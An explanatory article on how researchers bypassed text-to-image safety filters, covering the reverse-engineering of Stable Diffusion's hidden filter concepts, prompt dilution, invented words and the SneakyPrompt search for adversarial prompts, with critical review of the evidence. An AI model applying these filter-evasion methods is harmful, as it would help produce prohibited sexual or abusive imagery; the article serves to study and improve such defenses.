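# Bypassing the safety filters of text-to-image models with perturbed prompts

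## How does a safety filter decide what a text-to-image model may show?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. These models became widely known in 2022, when the American company OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 and the British company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than ten million people a day were using Stable Diffusion by February 2023. Because these models can produce sexual, violent or otherwise prohibited pictures, providers usually add a safety filter, which checks the prompt, the generated image or both and blocks prohibited content.

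Users can deliberately provoke some of a safety filter's mistakes. A perturbed prompt has some words or details changed but is meant to produce the same picture. It is an adversarial prompt if the filter blocked the original but passes the altered version, and the picture still comes out much as intended. Two studies did much to establish the problem. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out what that model's undocumented filter checks, and Yang and colleagues automated the search for adversarial prompts. Both results depend on how the model turns a prompt into a picture and what the filter measures during that process.

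### From prompt to picture

Given the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", an example from Rando and colleagues, Stable Diffusion first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This step comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places texts and images in one shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* that CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 entries. A common word like "horse" is usually one token, while a rare or invented word is split into several.

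A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar meanings lie close together. Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder unchanged, according to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the research group that developed the model. The encoder passes the generator a separate embedding for each token, not just one for the whole prompt.

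A diffusion model makes the picture. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) explains that in training, noise gradually covers a picture until nothing of it remains, and a neural network learns to predict and remove that noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. The prompt guides every step through cross-attention, in which the network compares each part of the unfinished picture with the embedding of each token and draws most on the tokens that match.

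Removing noise from full-size pictures takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, therefore moved the work into a compressed space. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each takes 786,432 numbers; the compressed version in Stable Diffusion takes 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. When the noise is gone, a decoder expands the result to full size in a single pass. An image filter can check the picture only after this step. Since the starting noise is random, the same prompt yields a different picture each time, so a filter may block one attempt and pass the next.

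Stable Diffusion's built-in filter checks a picture after the model has generated it. The filter computes the picture's CLIP embedding, compares it with the stored embeddings of 17 sensitive concepts, and blacks out the picture if its embedding is too close to any of them.

### What "too close" means

CLIP consists of a text encoder and an image encoder, which produce embeddings in the same space. Radford and colleagues trained them on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 pairs and compared every image with every text, more than a billion combinations in all. Training moved the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart. The embedding of a horse photograph therefore ends up near that of the text "a photo of a horse".

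The measure of nearness is cosine similarity, that is, how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) gives the formula, which divides the dot product of the two embeddings by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Suppose two embeddings had only two numbers each, (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, for embeddings that point in exactly the same direction, whatever their lengths, such as (3, 4) and (6, 8). Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. Beyond this, a filter of this type needs only a threshold above which it blocks.

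CLIP learned which texts accompany which images on the internet, not what is harmful, so a high score means only that a picture and a phrase go well together as image and caption. CLIP also has known gaps, which any filter that relies on it inherits. OpenAI's introduction to the model, *CLIP*, reports that CLIP is barely better than guessing at counting objects, that it does poorly on images unlike its training data, and that its classifications can change with the wording of the categories.

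### Filters on the text, on the image and on both

Yang and colleagues found no published classification of the filters in use and drew up their own, by what the filter examines.

A text filter examines the prompt. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. More elaborate versions block prompts whose embeddings lie near those of forbidden phrases, or use a classifier to sort prompts into sensitive and harmless. Text filters have the advantage that they can block a request before any image is generated, but paraphrases can get past them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that testers of early versions found "visual synonyms", innocent words for things that look like the prohibited ones. A word list can't include all of these without also banning many ordinary words. Filters that compare embeddings do better because a paraphrase tends to lie near the original, but they still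 check only the prompt and not the image.

An image filter examines the generated image, typically with a classifier trained on labelled examples of prohibited and permitted images. The wording of the user's request no longer matters, which is a considerable strength. But the classifier recognises only what its examples showed, and in the proportions in which they showed it. OpenAI encountered this problem with images that were harmless except for one small area. On a test set of 64 difficult images, many of them of this kind, the first version of its classifier for sexual content caught one. Better settings and cleaner labels raised the figure to 31. The developers then raised it to 41 by pasting small offensive patches into harmless training images, and to 50 by having the classifier look at three sections of each image instead of only the centre. Developers can therefore reduce this weakness,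 but they have to know about it first.

The remaining type of filter uses text and images together, and Stable Diffusion's filter is one example. The text is a stored list of concepts, and the filter doesn't check the user's prompt. This type is flexible because adding a category takes only a phrase and a threshold, whereas an image classifier would need thousands of labelled pictures. However, it can also block images because of CLIP's accidental associations. Rando and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 15 times for a non-explicit picture of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, and the filter blocked eight of the results. It blocked none when they used the same prompt with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". Fifteen attempts are too few to establish a rate, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

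A provider can filter at more than one stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a service that checks the request, any images the user supplies and the finished picture.

### Why filter and generator disagree

A filter and a generator are separate models that learned different tasks, usually from different data, so they can treat the same prompt differently even without an attack. OpenAI first labelled training images for its DALL·E 3 classifier automatically, by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts. The labels were unreliable because flagged prompts could still produce safe images. An attacker looks for the opposite case, a prompt that the filter classifies as harmless but that still leads the generator to produce an image the filter is meant to block.

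This is an instance of a more general weakness. Computer vision researchers have long known that a small, carefully chosen change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a classifier put it in the wrong category. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. Changes to text are harder to hide because words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by tiny amounts. Attacks on language systems have therefore relied on misspellings that people can still read easily, or on synonyms that preserve the meaning.

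Made-up words are a further possibility with image generators. A word list ignores a string it does not contain, but the text encoder splits any string into tokens and turns them into an embedding that influences the picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) showed that this influence can be specific. Other researchers had already noticed that a certain gibberish phrase made DALL·E 2 draw birds, and had suggested that the model had a hidden vocabulary. Millière suggested instead that the phrase may borrow its meaning from Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families, which begin with the same tokens. Millière then created invented words, each combining fragments of the German, Italian, French and Spanish words for one thing, and DALL·E 2 drew birds, butterflies and rabbits as intended.

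The demonstrations are sample pictures of harmless subjects, made with no filter in place and reported without success rates. These gaps hardly matter for a word list, which cannot contain a word that someone has just invented. But the demonstrations give no evidence that invented words get past an image filter, which Millière recommends as a complement. The invented words also do not work reliably across models. One that produced butterflies in DALL·E 2 produced mushrooms in DALL·E mini, a smaller and unrelated model, presumably because the two learned from different data and split words differently.

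Yang and colleagues put the general idea into a definition. Write F(M, p) = 1 if the filter F judges the picture that model M makes from prompt p to be sensitive, and 0 if it does not. A prompt pₐ is then adversarial relative to a blocked prompt pₜ when

F(M, pₜ) = 1, F(M, pₐ) = 0, and M(pₐ) shows much the same thing as M(pₜ).

A prompt bypasses the filter only if it passes and the model still draws what the filter was meant to block. A request for a teapot passes without bypassing anything, because teapots aren't blocked. As a harmless illustration, the team set up a filter that blocked cats and dogs, then found sentences in which an unrelated word replaced "cat" and DALL·E 2 still drew a cat.

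In their geometric explanation, any filter, whatever it examines, in effect draws a boundary through the space of text embeddings, with blocked prompts on one side and permitted prompts on the other. Prompts that mean roughly the same thing form a ball in that space. If the boundary cuts through the ball, some prompts with the prohibited meaning lie on the permitted side, and an attacker only needs to find one. This is a simplification, at least for filters that examine images, because the random starting noise can put the same prompt on either side. It does explain why fixing individual failures doesn't solve the problem, since each fix moves the boundary only a little and it still cuts through the ball.

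### Who controls the filter

This matters only where the filter is a real obstacle, and often it is not. Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and alter it. In its August 2022 announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI described the filter as included by default, with parameters that users could readily adjust. Users can also switch the filter off, as the trade publication ActuIA noted, so a person who runs the model at home does not need adversarial prompts.

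DALL·E 2 is a closed service, reachable only through its provider. The user sends a prompt, receives either a picture or a refusal, and cannot change anything in between, so an attacker mainly has to work by changing the prompt's wording. Even a refusal is of some use to the attacker, because it shows which side of the filter's boundary the prompt fell on. However, queries usually cost money, so an attack that needs more attempts is more expensive.

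A company that builds a website on Stable Diffusion and keeps the filter on its own servers turns an open-weight model into a closed service, and its visitors face the same barrier as users of DALL·E 2. CompVis had warned such companies that the model was not fit for products without additional safety mechanisms. A weakness in the default filter is a practical problem for these companies.

### Where to put the threshold

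Whoever controls the filter has to decide how strict it should be. A stricter filter lets through fewer prohibited images (false negatives) but blocks more harmless ones (false positives). For example, if three harmless images have similarity scores of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.27 to some prohibited concept, and three prohibited images score 0.24, 0.29 and 0.31, a threshold of 0.28 allows all the harmless images but misses a prohibited one. Lowering the threshold to 0.23 catches every prohibited image but also blocks a harmless one. No threshold gets all six right, because the scores overlap.

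Only a better filter can reduce both the harmless images wrongly flagged and the prohibited ones missed, or reduce one without increasing the other. After OpenAI corrected its faulty training labels with a tool that examined the pictures themselves, the classifier wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless test images, down from 16.9%, and still caught about 87% of prohibited ones.

Error rates of that size still lead to many wrongly blocked images when most requests are innocent. The finished classifier caught 88.1% of the prohibited images in the same test and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless ones. If one picture in a hundred were prohibited, a filter with these rates would stop 88 of the 100 prohibited pictures among 10,000, but also about 1,030 harmless ones. A provider can use such a filter only if users tolerate these mistakes, so providers are under constant pressure to raise the threshold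 and let more through.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the filter is used for. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering image models away from inappropriate content, does not use Stable Diffusion's filter in its measurements because the filter raises too many false alarms, but describes it as quite suitable for warning users and holding back doubtful images.

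## What did researchers find inside Stable Diffusion's filter?

When Stability AI released version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, anyone could read the code of its safety filter, but it did not show what the filter blocked. The 17 sensitive concepts appeared only as embeddings, and the documentation did not give the phrases behind them. That autumn, Rando and four colleagues recovered the phrases and looked for pictures that the filter misjudged. They presented the results at a workshop on machine learning safety at the NeurIPS 2022 conference.

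### Seventeen thresholds and an adjustment

Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The scale reaches 1, but CLIP seldom scores a picture and a text much above 0.3, even when the text describes the picture well. The filter blacks out a picture if its similarity to any one concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

There are also three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. A match with one of these does not block the picture. Instead it lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01, so that the filter is stricter about sexual content when a child seems to be in the picture. If s is the picture's similarity to a concept and t is that concept's threshold, the filter blocks the picture when

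s − t + a > 0

for at least one of the 17 concepts. The adjustment a is normally 0 and rises to 0.01 after a special-care match. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.19. Without a special-care match the sum is −0.005 and the picture passes. With one, the threshold in effect drops to 0.18, the sum is 0.005, and the filter blocks the picture. An adjustment of 0.01 is less trivial than it looks, since only 0.04 separates the lowest threshold from the highest.

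The paper's main text describes the adjustment as above, but the algorithm outline in its appendix reverses the two cases, which would make the filter more lenient towards pictures of children. The published code agrees with the main text. In the copy from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the software library containing the filter, the adjustment starts at 0 and becomes 0.01 once a special-care concept matches. Boykis (2022), in *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, quotes the same lines as they stood in November 2022, so the appendix most likely contains a mistake.

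The developers set the thresholds and the adjustment by hand. Boykis, who had worked on content moderation, was struck that the filter for such an advanced model still relied on human judgment and a short list to decide what to block.

### Guessing the hidden concepts

The method for recovering the phrases came from password cracking. A well-run website stores a hash of each password rather than the password itself. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals the hashes can still guess passwords by hashing every word in a dictionary and comparing the results with the stolen values. This method, called a dictionary attack, is very effective when the password is an ordinary word but hopeless when it is long and random.

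Rando and colleagues treated the filter's 17 stored embeddings like password hashes. CLIP's text encoder is public, so they could run it on a large collection of candidate words and compare the results with the stored embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the phrase. This was easier than cracking a password because the hidden phrases were probably short, in English and on a predictable subject. Near misses also helped, since phrases with similar meanings have similar embeddings, whereas similar passwords have unrelated hashes. The team could therefore use the best single-word matches for an unsolved concept to guess a two-word phrase.

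The documentation did not name the version of CLIP that the filter used, so the team had to search through proposed changes to the code to identify it. The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that anyone can rent for less than a dollar.

The team recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, as well as two of the three special-care concepts. For the other three, its guesses had similarities between 0.93 and 0.95. After the paper came out, the team learned of a plain list of the concepts in an online repository of LAION, the organisation that compiled the model's training images. The list confirmed the exact matches and supplied the missing phrases. One guess was wrong in an important detail, as it referred to a person when the actual phrase referred to a child. A similarity of 0.93 therefore indicates the right subject but not the exact wording. The list also contained five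 special-care concepts, while Stable Diffusion uses three, and nobody has explained the difference.

All 17 concepts concerned nudity or sex. The filter did not check for violence or gore, so the team easily generated violent pictures, including some of children, without adversarial prompts. The special-care concepts did not block these pictures because they only tighten the thresholds for sexual content.

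Public descriptions of the filter made it sound broader than it was. Stability AI's release announcement said that the classifier "understands concepts and other factors" and removes outputs that users may not want. Hugging Face's documentation page *Safe Stable Diffusion* describes the component as estimating whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful". A company building a drawing app for children could reasonably have concluded from either description that the filter covered violence, and so seen no need to add its own. This seems to be the most serious practical consequence of the missing documentation.

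The evidence for this part of the paper is about as strong as evidence on a safety filter can be. Anyone can embed the recovered phrases and check that they match the stored numbers, without relying on a sample of pictures. The phrases also match an independent list.

### Missed pictures and false alarms

The filter also missed some of the sexual content it was meant to block. The team attributes this to what they call prompt dilution, in which a prompt includes extra details unrelated to the prohibited subject. CLIP produces one embedding for the whole image, so adding details moves that embedding further from the embedding of any single phrase.

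In an invented example, a concept has a threshold of 0.19. A picture that shows only the prohibited subject might score 0.24, so the filter blocks it. Adding a few unrelated objects might lower the score to 0.20, which is still high enough to be blocked. In a crowded scene, the score might fall to 0.17, and the picture passes. The prohibited part is as explicit as before, and a person would judge the picture by it, but the filter's score is closer to an average over the whole picture.

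Dilution requires no knowledge of the hidden concepts, so keeping them secret could not have prevented it. Rando and colleagues describe their analysis as illustrative, and it shows that the weakness exists but not how common it is. They report that one diluted prompt evaded the filter around half the time, but they do not give the number of attempts and offer only a few other examples. They also did not measure how the similarity falls as details are added.

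The researchers suggest dividing the picture into its components and checking each one, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, or adding a text filter that examines the prompt. Checking each component could cause more false alarms, a drawback the paper doesn't discuss. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless components and a picture has ten of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, assuming the errors are independent.

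False alarms were already a problem. In the swimming-pool test, all the blocked pictures of Donald Trump shown in the paper exceeded the threshold for the same concept, a general label for material unsuitable for the workplace. The team concluded that CLIP places pictures of Trump near that label. They see this as a problem of fairness as well as accuracy, because such a filter treats some subjects worse than others for reasons unrelated to its purpose. They also found abstract images that matched both a special-care concept and a sexual one. Boykis got a black square after asking for dolphins.

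*Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) describes a larger test, which generated pictures from dictionary terms, including ordinary ones such as "soccer ball". The filter blacked out 4,620 pictures, or 1.76%, which implies a total of about 262,000. Some of these were plainly mistakes, such as the blocked pictures for "system clock", and the filter also let some sexual pictures through. The study does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones, so the filter's false positive rate cannot be determined from the 1.76% figure.

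### Should the concepts have been secret?

Before publication, the team sent its findings to the developers, who acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the concepts to spare users exposure to explicit terms. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a contribution to the model's public description, natolambert gave a different reason, that hiding the concepts would make the filter harder to reverse-engineer. In the discussion below that text, a user asked for at least broad hints of what the filter detected besides nudity, but it detected nothing else.

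Rando and colleagues accept that sparing users explicit terms is a valid reason to hide the filter's concepts, but think the disadvantages outweigh it. They cite a principle of cryptography, from Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should remain secure even when its workings are known. If a filter's concepts are public, outsiders can find the gaps and developers can add the concepts their own products need. Secrecy also makes abuse harder to notice, since a provider could use the same mechanism to suppress a political subject without anyone seeing it in the code.

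Their other proposals concern how developers handle weaknesses. Software companies usually have a security policy and a contact for outsiders to report flaws, and public databases list known vulnerabilities. The team wanted the same for image models. They also favoured releasing models in stages, and considered Stable Diffusion a poor example of this. Its full public release came only 12 days after the company announced a controlled release for researchers, and the developers added the filter to the code three days before the public release.

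The case against secrecy is convincing for this filter. A warning above the list would have protected users from explicit terms, and secrecy added less than a dollar to the cost of reverse engineering. The case is weaker for a closed service, because a dictionary attack needs the stored embeddings, which the provider can keep on its own servers. Secrecy there at least makes an attacker spend more time and queries, though a provider would be unwise to rely on it. A provider could also do what the team asks and still keep some secrecy, by stating that its filter covers sexual content and omits violence without publishing every phrase and threshold.

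The filter's documentation improved little afterwards. CompVis' later *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* has "More information needed" where it should describe the model and its developer.

### From filtering pictures to filtering training data

The team's last recommendation was the closest to what Stability AI later did, and may have been the most influential. They argued that removing sensitive material from the training data is probably much more effective than any output filter. Users of an open-weight model can delete an output filter, but they can't as easily teach the model material it was never trained on.

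According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company trained the next major version, released in November 2022, on images after removing adult content with a classifier from LAION. Some users protested. Emad Mostaque, then head of the company, defended the change, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes nude images and causes protests*. He objected to an open model that had learned from both sexual content and pictures of children, because it could combine the two. He added that it is hard to remove something from a trained model and much easier to add it.

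Filtering the training data involved the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that the classifier had also removed many harmless pictures of people, so version 2.0 drew people badly. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter by raising the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98 on the classifier's scale of 0 to 1, according to its model card. A picture with a score of 0.5 would have been removed for version 2.0 but kept for version 2.1. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), a study of how to remove a subject from a finished model, found that version 2.0 could still generate nudity despite the stricter setting.

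Version 1.5, a late release in the older series, shows what happens without careful curation. In a case study for Partnership on AI (2024), the child-protection organisation Thorn reports that offenders have used this version widely to produce child sexual abuse material. Thorn calls the risk from it uniquely high, partly because the training data contained such material and partly because the data combined explicit pictures of adults with innocent ones of children. Stability AI has since committed, in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, to keep those two kinds of picture apart in training.

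The standard software for version 2.1 and its successor SDXL no longer includes the original filter by default, though developers can add it themselves, according to answers on Hugging Face's user forum in *How to enable safety checker in stable-diffusion-2-1 pipeline?* and *SDXL Safety Checker*. Adding it does not fix the old gaps. *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a text filter as an alternative, reports that SDXL produced violent and sexual pictures even with the checker switched on.

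Stability AI again removed explicit images before training Stable Diffusion 3, according to *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024). In its transparency report for April 2024 to April 2025, the company says it also searches its models for harmful abilities before release and trains them further to remove any it finds. In *Stable Safety*, its current statement, the company promises to filter prompts and outputs on its hosted services, but it relies on filtered training data for the models people download.

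This safeguard is even harder for outsiders to examine than the old one. The 17 concepts were in the code, in a form that took a minute of computing to decode, but a finished model comes with no list of the pictures its developers left out. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) had to choose its own cut-off for unsafe training images, and notes that makers of text-to-image models usually do not disclose such details.

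## What did SneakyPrompt show, and how strong is its evidence?

Rando and colleagues could read the code of Stable Diffusion's filter, and they wrote their diluted prompts by hand. Yang and colleagues, from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, tested whether a program they called SneakyPrompt could find adversarial prompts without seeing the filter. They posted the study in May 2023 and revised it that November for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference.

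### What the attacker knows

SneakyPrompt assumes an attacker who can send only a limited number of queries to a closed service. The attacker can also run a CLIP text encoder on their own computer as often as they like. For Stable Diffusion, this can be the same encoder that the model uses. DALL·E 2's encoder isn't public, so the attacker has to use a related version of CLIP.

SneakyPrompt works nearly as well with a substitute encoder as with the target model's own. Against Stable Diffusion's default filter, every search using a different encoder still succeeded, after an average of 9.51 queries. With the matching encoder the average was 9.60, and the only real benefit was that the images were somewhat closer to the intended ones. A provider would therefore gain little protection from this attack by keeping its encoder secret.

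The study's main metric, the bypass rate, measures only whether the altered prompt passes the filter. The paper's definition of an adversarial prompt also requires that the filter blocked the original prompt and that the picture stays much the same. The strength of the evidence depends largely on these two conditions.

### A search that learns from refusals

SneakyPrompt takes a blocked prompt, replaces the words most likely to have triggered the filter and sends the new version to the service. The program records a penalty if the filter blocks the new version and a reward if a picture comes back. The reward is larger the closer the picture's embedding is to that of the original prompt. A small neural network learns from these scores which replacements to try next, a form of trial and error called reinforcement learning. The search ends when a picture matches the original description well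 enough or when further attempts no longer seem worthwhile.

In the team's harmless test with cats and dogs, the sentence "I couldn't resist petting the adorable little glucose" passed the filter, and DALL·E 2 drew a cat. The replacements in this test are ordinary English words, unlike Millière's invented ones, and have no obvious connection with animals. The rest of the sentence probably helped, since "petting" and "adorable little" already suggest a small animal. The example therefore doesn't show that the model treats "glucose" as a word for "cat". Testing the sentence without "glucose" would have shown how much the word contributed.

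### The results

The team had ChatGPT write 200 prompts for prohibited pictures and 100 harmless ones about cats or dogs. They tested six filters on Stable Diffusion, as well as the filter OpenAI had built into DALL·E 2. For *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) had people sort prompts from several earlier studies, and the annotators classed all 200 of the prohibited prompts from SneakyPrompt as nudity or sexual content. The results therefore provide little evidence about filters for violence or hate, although the study describes its subject as unsafe content in general.

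The table gives the results for a new search and for re-use, in which someone sends a successful prompt again.

| Filter | Unaltered prompts blocked | Bypass rate, new search | Average queries | Bypass rate, re-use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's default filter | 63% | 100% | 9.51 | 69.35% |
| Word list | 100% | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Text classifier | 94% | 78.84% | 19.65 | 100% |
| Image classifier | 75% | 100% | 17.18 | 71.52% |
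| Image classifier using CLIP | 82% | 100% | 22.28 | 69.71% |
| Cat and dog image classifier | 81% | 99.43% | 17.25 | 59.25% |
| DALL·E 2's own filter | 100% | 57.15% | 24.49 | 100% |

On Stable Diffusion, new searches averaged a 96.37% bypass rate and 14.68 queries. DALL·E 2 was harder to bypass, but searches still succeeded more than half the time after about 25 queries, which is a serious result for a commercial service. With only 200 prompts, the DALL·E 2 rate could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction by chance. The results are less certain for other kinds of prompt, because all 200 came from one language model.

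Re-use fails more often against image filters because the random starting noise produces a different picture each time, while a text filter checks the same words and returns the same result. The search can also succeed by luck because it makes several attempts. If half of the pictures from a prompt would pass, the search will probably get one through, while a person who sends the prompt once more has only an even chance.

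DALL·E 2's re-use rate of 100% resembles that of a text filter, which suggests that a check on the prompt did most of the blocking. The rate counts only prompts that had already passed once, so it excludes the roughly 43% that never did.

### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

Older methods could also get past Stable Diffusion's default filter. The team tested TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE, three programs that other researchers had written to fool text classifiers with misspellings or substitute words. The programs' bypass rates in new searches ranged from 94% to 100%, but they needed between 28 and 43 queries on average, about three to four and a half times as many as SneakyPrompt. A brute-force search, which tries replacements at random, always succeeded but took 1,094 queries on average. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the number of queries, which saves money when each query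 is charged for, but an attacker willing to make more queries could succeed without it.

The differences were larger when prompts were re-used. The three older programs' prompts got past the filter only 27% to 39% of the time, compared with 69% for SneakyPrompt's. The older programs make small changes to the wording, which often got a picture through once by luck. They also don't check whether the picture still shows what the original prompt described.

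The team also re-tested Rando and colleagues' hand-written prompts, sending each one five times. Against Stable Diffusion's default filter, 33.30% of the attempts passed, a lower rate than the one in two that Rando and colleagues had reported for a single prompt. None passed on DALL·E 2, as one would expect if it checked the prompt, because dilution adds harmless details but leaves the prohibited words in place. The three text programs had rates of 0%, 0% and 1% on DALL·E 2. SneakyPrompt's clearest advance is therefore on DALL·E 2, where the earlier methods in the comparison almost always failed.

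### The filter that missed a third of the originals

Stable Diffusion's default filter blocked only 63% of the unaltered prompts, so 74 of the 200 passed without any attack. By the study's definition, these 74 can't have adversarial versions, because the filter never blocked the originals. A 100% bypass rate is less impressive against this filter than against one that blocks nearly everything.

Many of the remaining prompts were probably close to the limit. The team converted each filter's output to a scale from 0 to 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as prohibited. With the default filter, the unaltered prompts averaged 0.546 and the adversarial ones 0.441, so a small drop was enough. The text classifier's average had to fall much further, from 0.976 to 0.482, and this was also the hardest Stable Diffusion filter for SneakyPrompt to bypass.

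Other evidence confirms that the default filter is weak. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a project in which people deliberately tried to generate unsafe pictures, found that the filter flagged only 40% of the pictures that people had marked as unsafe. It missed some of the rest because they showed violence or other subjects it was never meant to cover. That doesn't explain the 63%, because those prompts were sexual, although some of them may have produced tame pictures.

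Re-used prompts from the older programs, and those of Rando and colleagues, passed about as often as unaltered prompts, 37% of which passed. The comparison is rough, since the hand-written prompts described different scenes, but SneakyPrompt's 69% re-use figure is clearly higher.

### Did the pictures still show what the filter was meant to block?

A prompt can pass the filter because the picture has become harmless, and the bypass rate counts this as a success. To check the content, Yang and colleagues relied mainly on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how different two sets of images are. It compares the average and spread of the numbers that an image-recognition network produces for each set, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. FID doesn't measure whether any particular picture is prohibited. A set in which some pictures are explicit and others harmless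 may score the same as one in which all the pictures differ slightly from the comparison set.

The scores are also easy to misread because they measure distance from two different sets of images. The paper's two reference values are measured against some 40,000 real sensitive images. Stable Diffusion's unfiltered pictures of the prohibited subjects score 113, and pictures of cats and dogs score 299. Against the same real images, re-used prompts on DALL·E 2 score 243, which is closer to the cats and dogs than to the prohibited pictures. Newly found prompts score 187 on DALL·E 2 and 132 on Stable Diffusion with its default filter. The paper also gives a score of 225 for re-used prompts on DALL·E 2, but that is the distance to Stable Diffusion's unfiltered pictures, so it can't be compared with the reference values.

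A high FID score on DALL·E 2 doesn't necessarily mean that the pictures were harmless, because the model's own style also affects FID and the team had no unfiltered DALL·E 2 pictures to compare them with. Style can't easily explain the rise from 187 to 243, since both figures come from the same model. The more likely reason is that the search keeps a picture that matched the original description well, while re-using a prompt gives whatever the model generates. All the re-used prompts passed the filter, but their pictures were probably further from what an attacker wanted.

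The team also used CLIP to measure how well each picture matched the original prompt. The average similarity was 0.298 for unfiltered pictures from the original prompts and between 0.267 and 0.289 for pictures from the adversarial ones. This only weakly supports the claim that the meaning survived, because the search had selected pictures for this same score. Having people count the prohibited pictures would have been better. *TokenProber* (2025), which presents a competing attack, reports that 34% of SneakyPrompt's adversarial prompts produced no prohibited content. A competitor has an interest in a high figure, but even half of that would make the published bypass rates noticeably too optimistic.

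### Larger filters and English-only filters

Yang and colleagues conclude that filters with more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, resist the attack better. The text classifier fits this conclusion, with 67 million parameters and the lowest bypass rate on Stable Diffusion. But SneakyPrompt needed 22.28 queries to get past the image classifier that uses CLIP, which has only 0.2 million parameters, compared with 17.18 for an ordinary image classifier with 2.3 million. The 0.2 million figure also leaves out CLIP itself, a far larger network that the classifier needs. Because the filters also differ in their training data and in what they examine, the experiment can't isolate the effect of size.

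The test of an English-only filter is more informative. A provider might hope to stop strange replacement words by rejecting any prompt that contains something other than English words. The team added this rule to each of the six Stable Diffusion filters and limited SneakyPrompt to 10,000 common English words. According to the results table, the average bypass rate in new searches fell by less than one percentage point, to 95.6%, and in re-use by 2.8 points, to 75.5%. The searches took about 2.6 more queries. (The paper's text gives a drop of 3.75 points and an increase of 3.11 queries, which don't match the table.)

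The rule did work against misspellings. TextBugger often swaps or changes letters, so the rule and the default filter together cut its bypass rate in new searches from 100% to 36%. TextFooler, which substitutes real words, stayed at 99%. Checking the vocabulary therefore does little against attacks that use ordinary words in unexpected places, as in the sentence about the glucose.

### Responses and re-tests

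The conference reviewers' one notable concern was that the study tested only one closed service, DALL·E 2. Yang and colleagues agreed that more tests would have helped, but replied that many other services lacked a well-documented API or were too expensive. The 57.15% figure therefore describes one company's filter in 2023 and can't be generalized to other closed services.

The team reported its findings to OpenAI and Stability AI. OpenAI did not respond to messages sent through its online portal and by email. Stability AI discussed the work in a video call and was interested in developing stronger filters with the team. The team put its explicit examples behind a password but published the program, which others can use to test their own filters or to bypass someone else's.

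Later researchers have used SneakyPrompt for comparison, and some checked the pictures more carefully. Jin and colleagues tried it on seven open-weight models with 400 prompts covering several kinds of harm. For each model, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, checked the prompt, and an image classifier checked the picture. A picture counted as harmful only if an automatic judge and a majority of five human annotators agreed, according to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*. SneakyPrompt's bypass rate ranged from 6.75% to 8.25% across the models, and its human-verified success rate from 6.25% to 8.25%.

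Thus few pictures got through, but nearly all of them were harmful. The attack may have worked no better than sending the prompts unaltered. In separate tests, GPT-4o-mini missed about 16% of prohibited prompts and the image classifier missed about 46% of prohibited pictures. If their mistakes were independent, about 7% of unaltered prohibited requests (0.16 × 0.46) would pass both checks. This is only an estimate, since the tests used different mixtures of prompts. GPT-4o-mini also wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless prompts.

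The same experiment shows that a bypass rate can be misleading. Two attacks that use language models to rewrite the prompt passed both checks about half the time, but most of what passed was harmless, and human-verified success never exceeded 8%.

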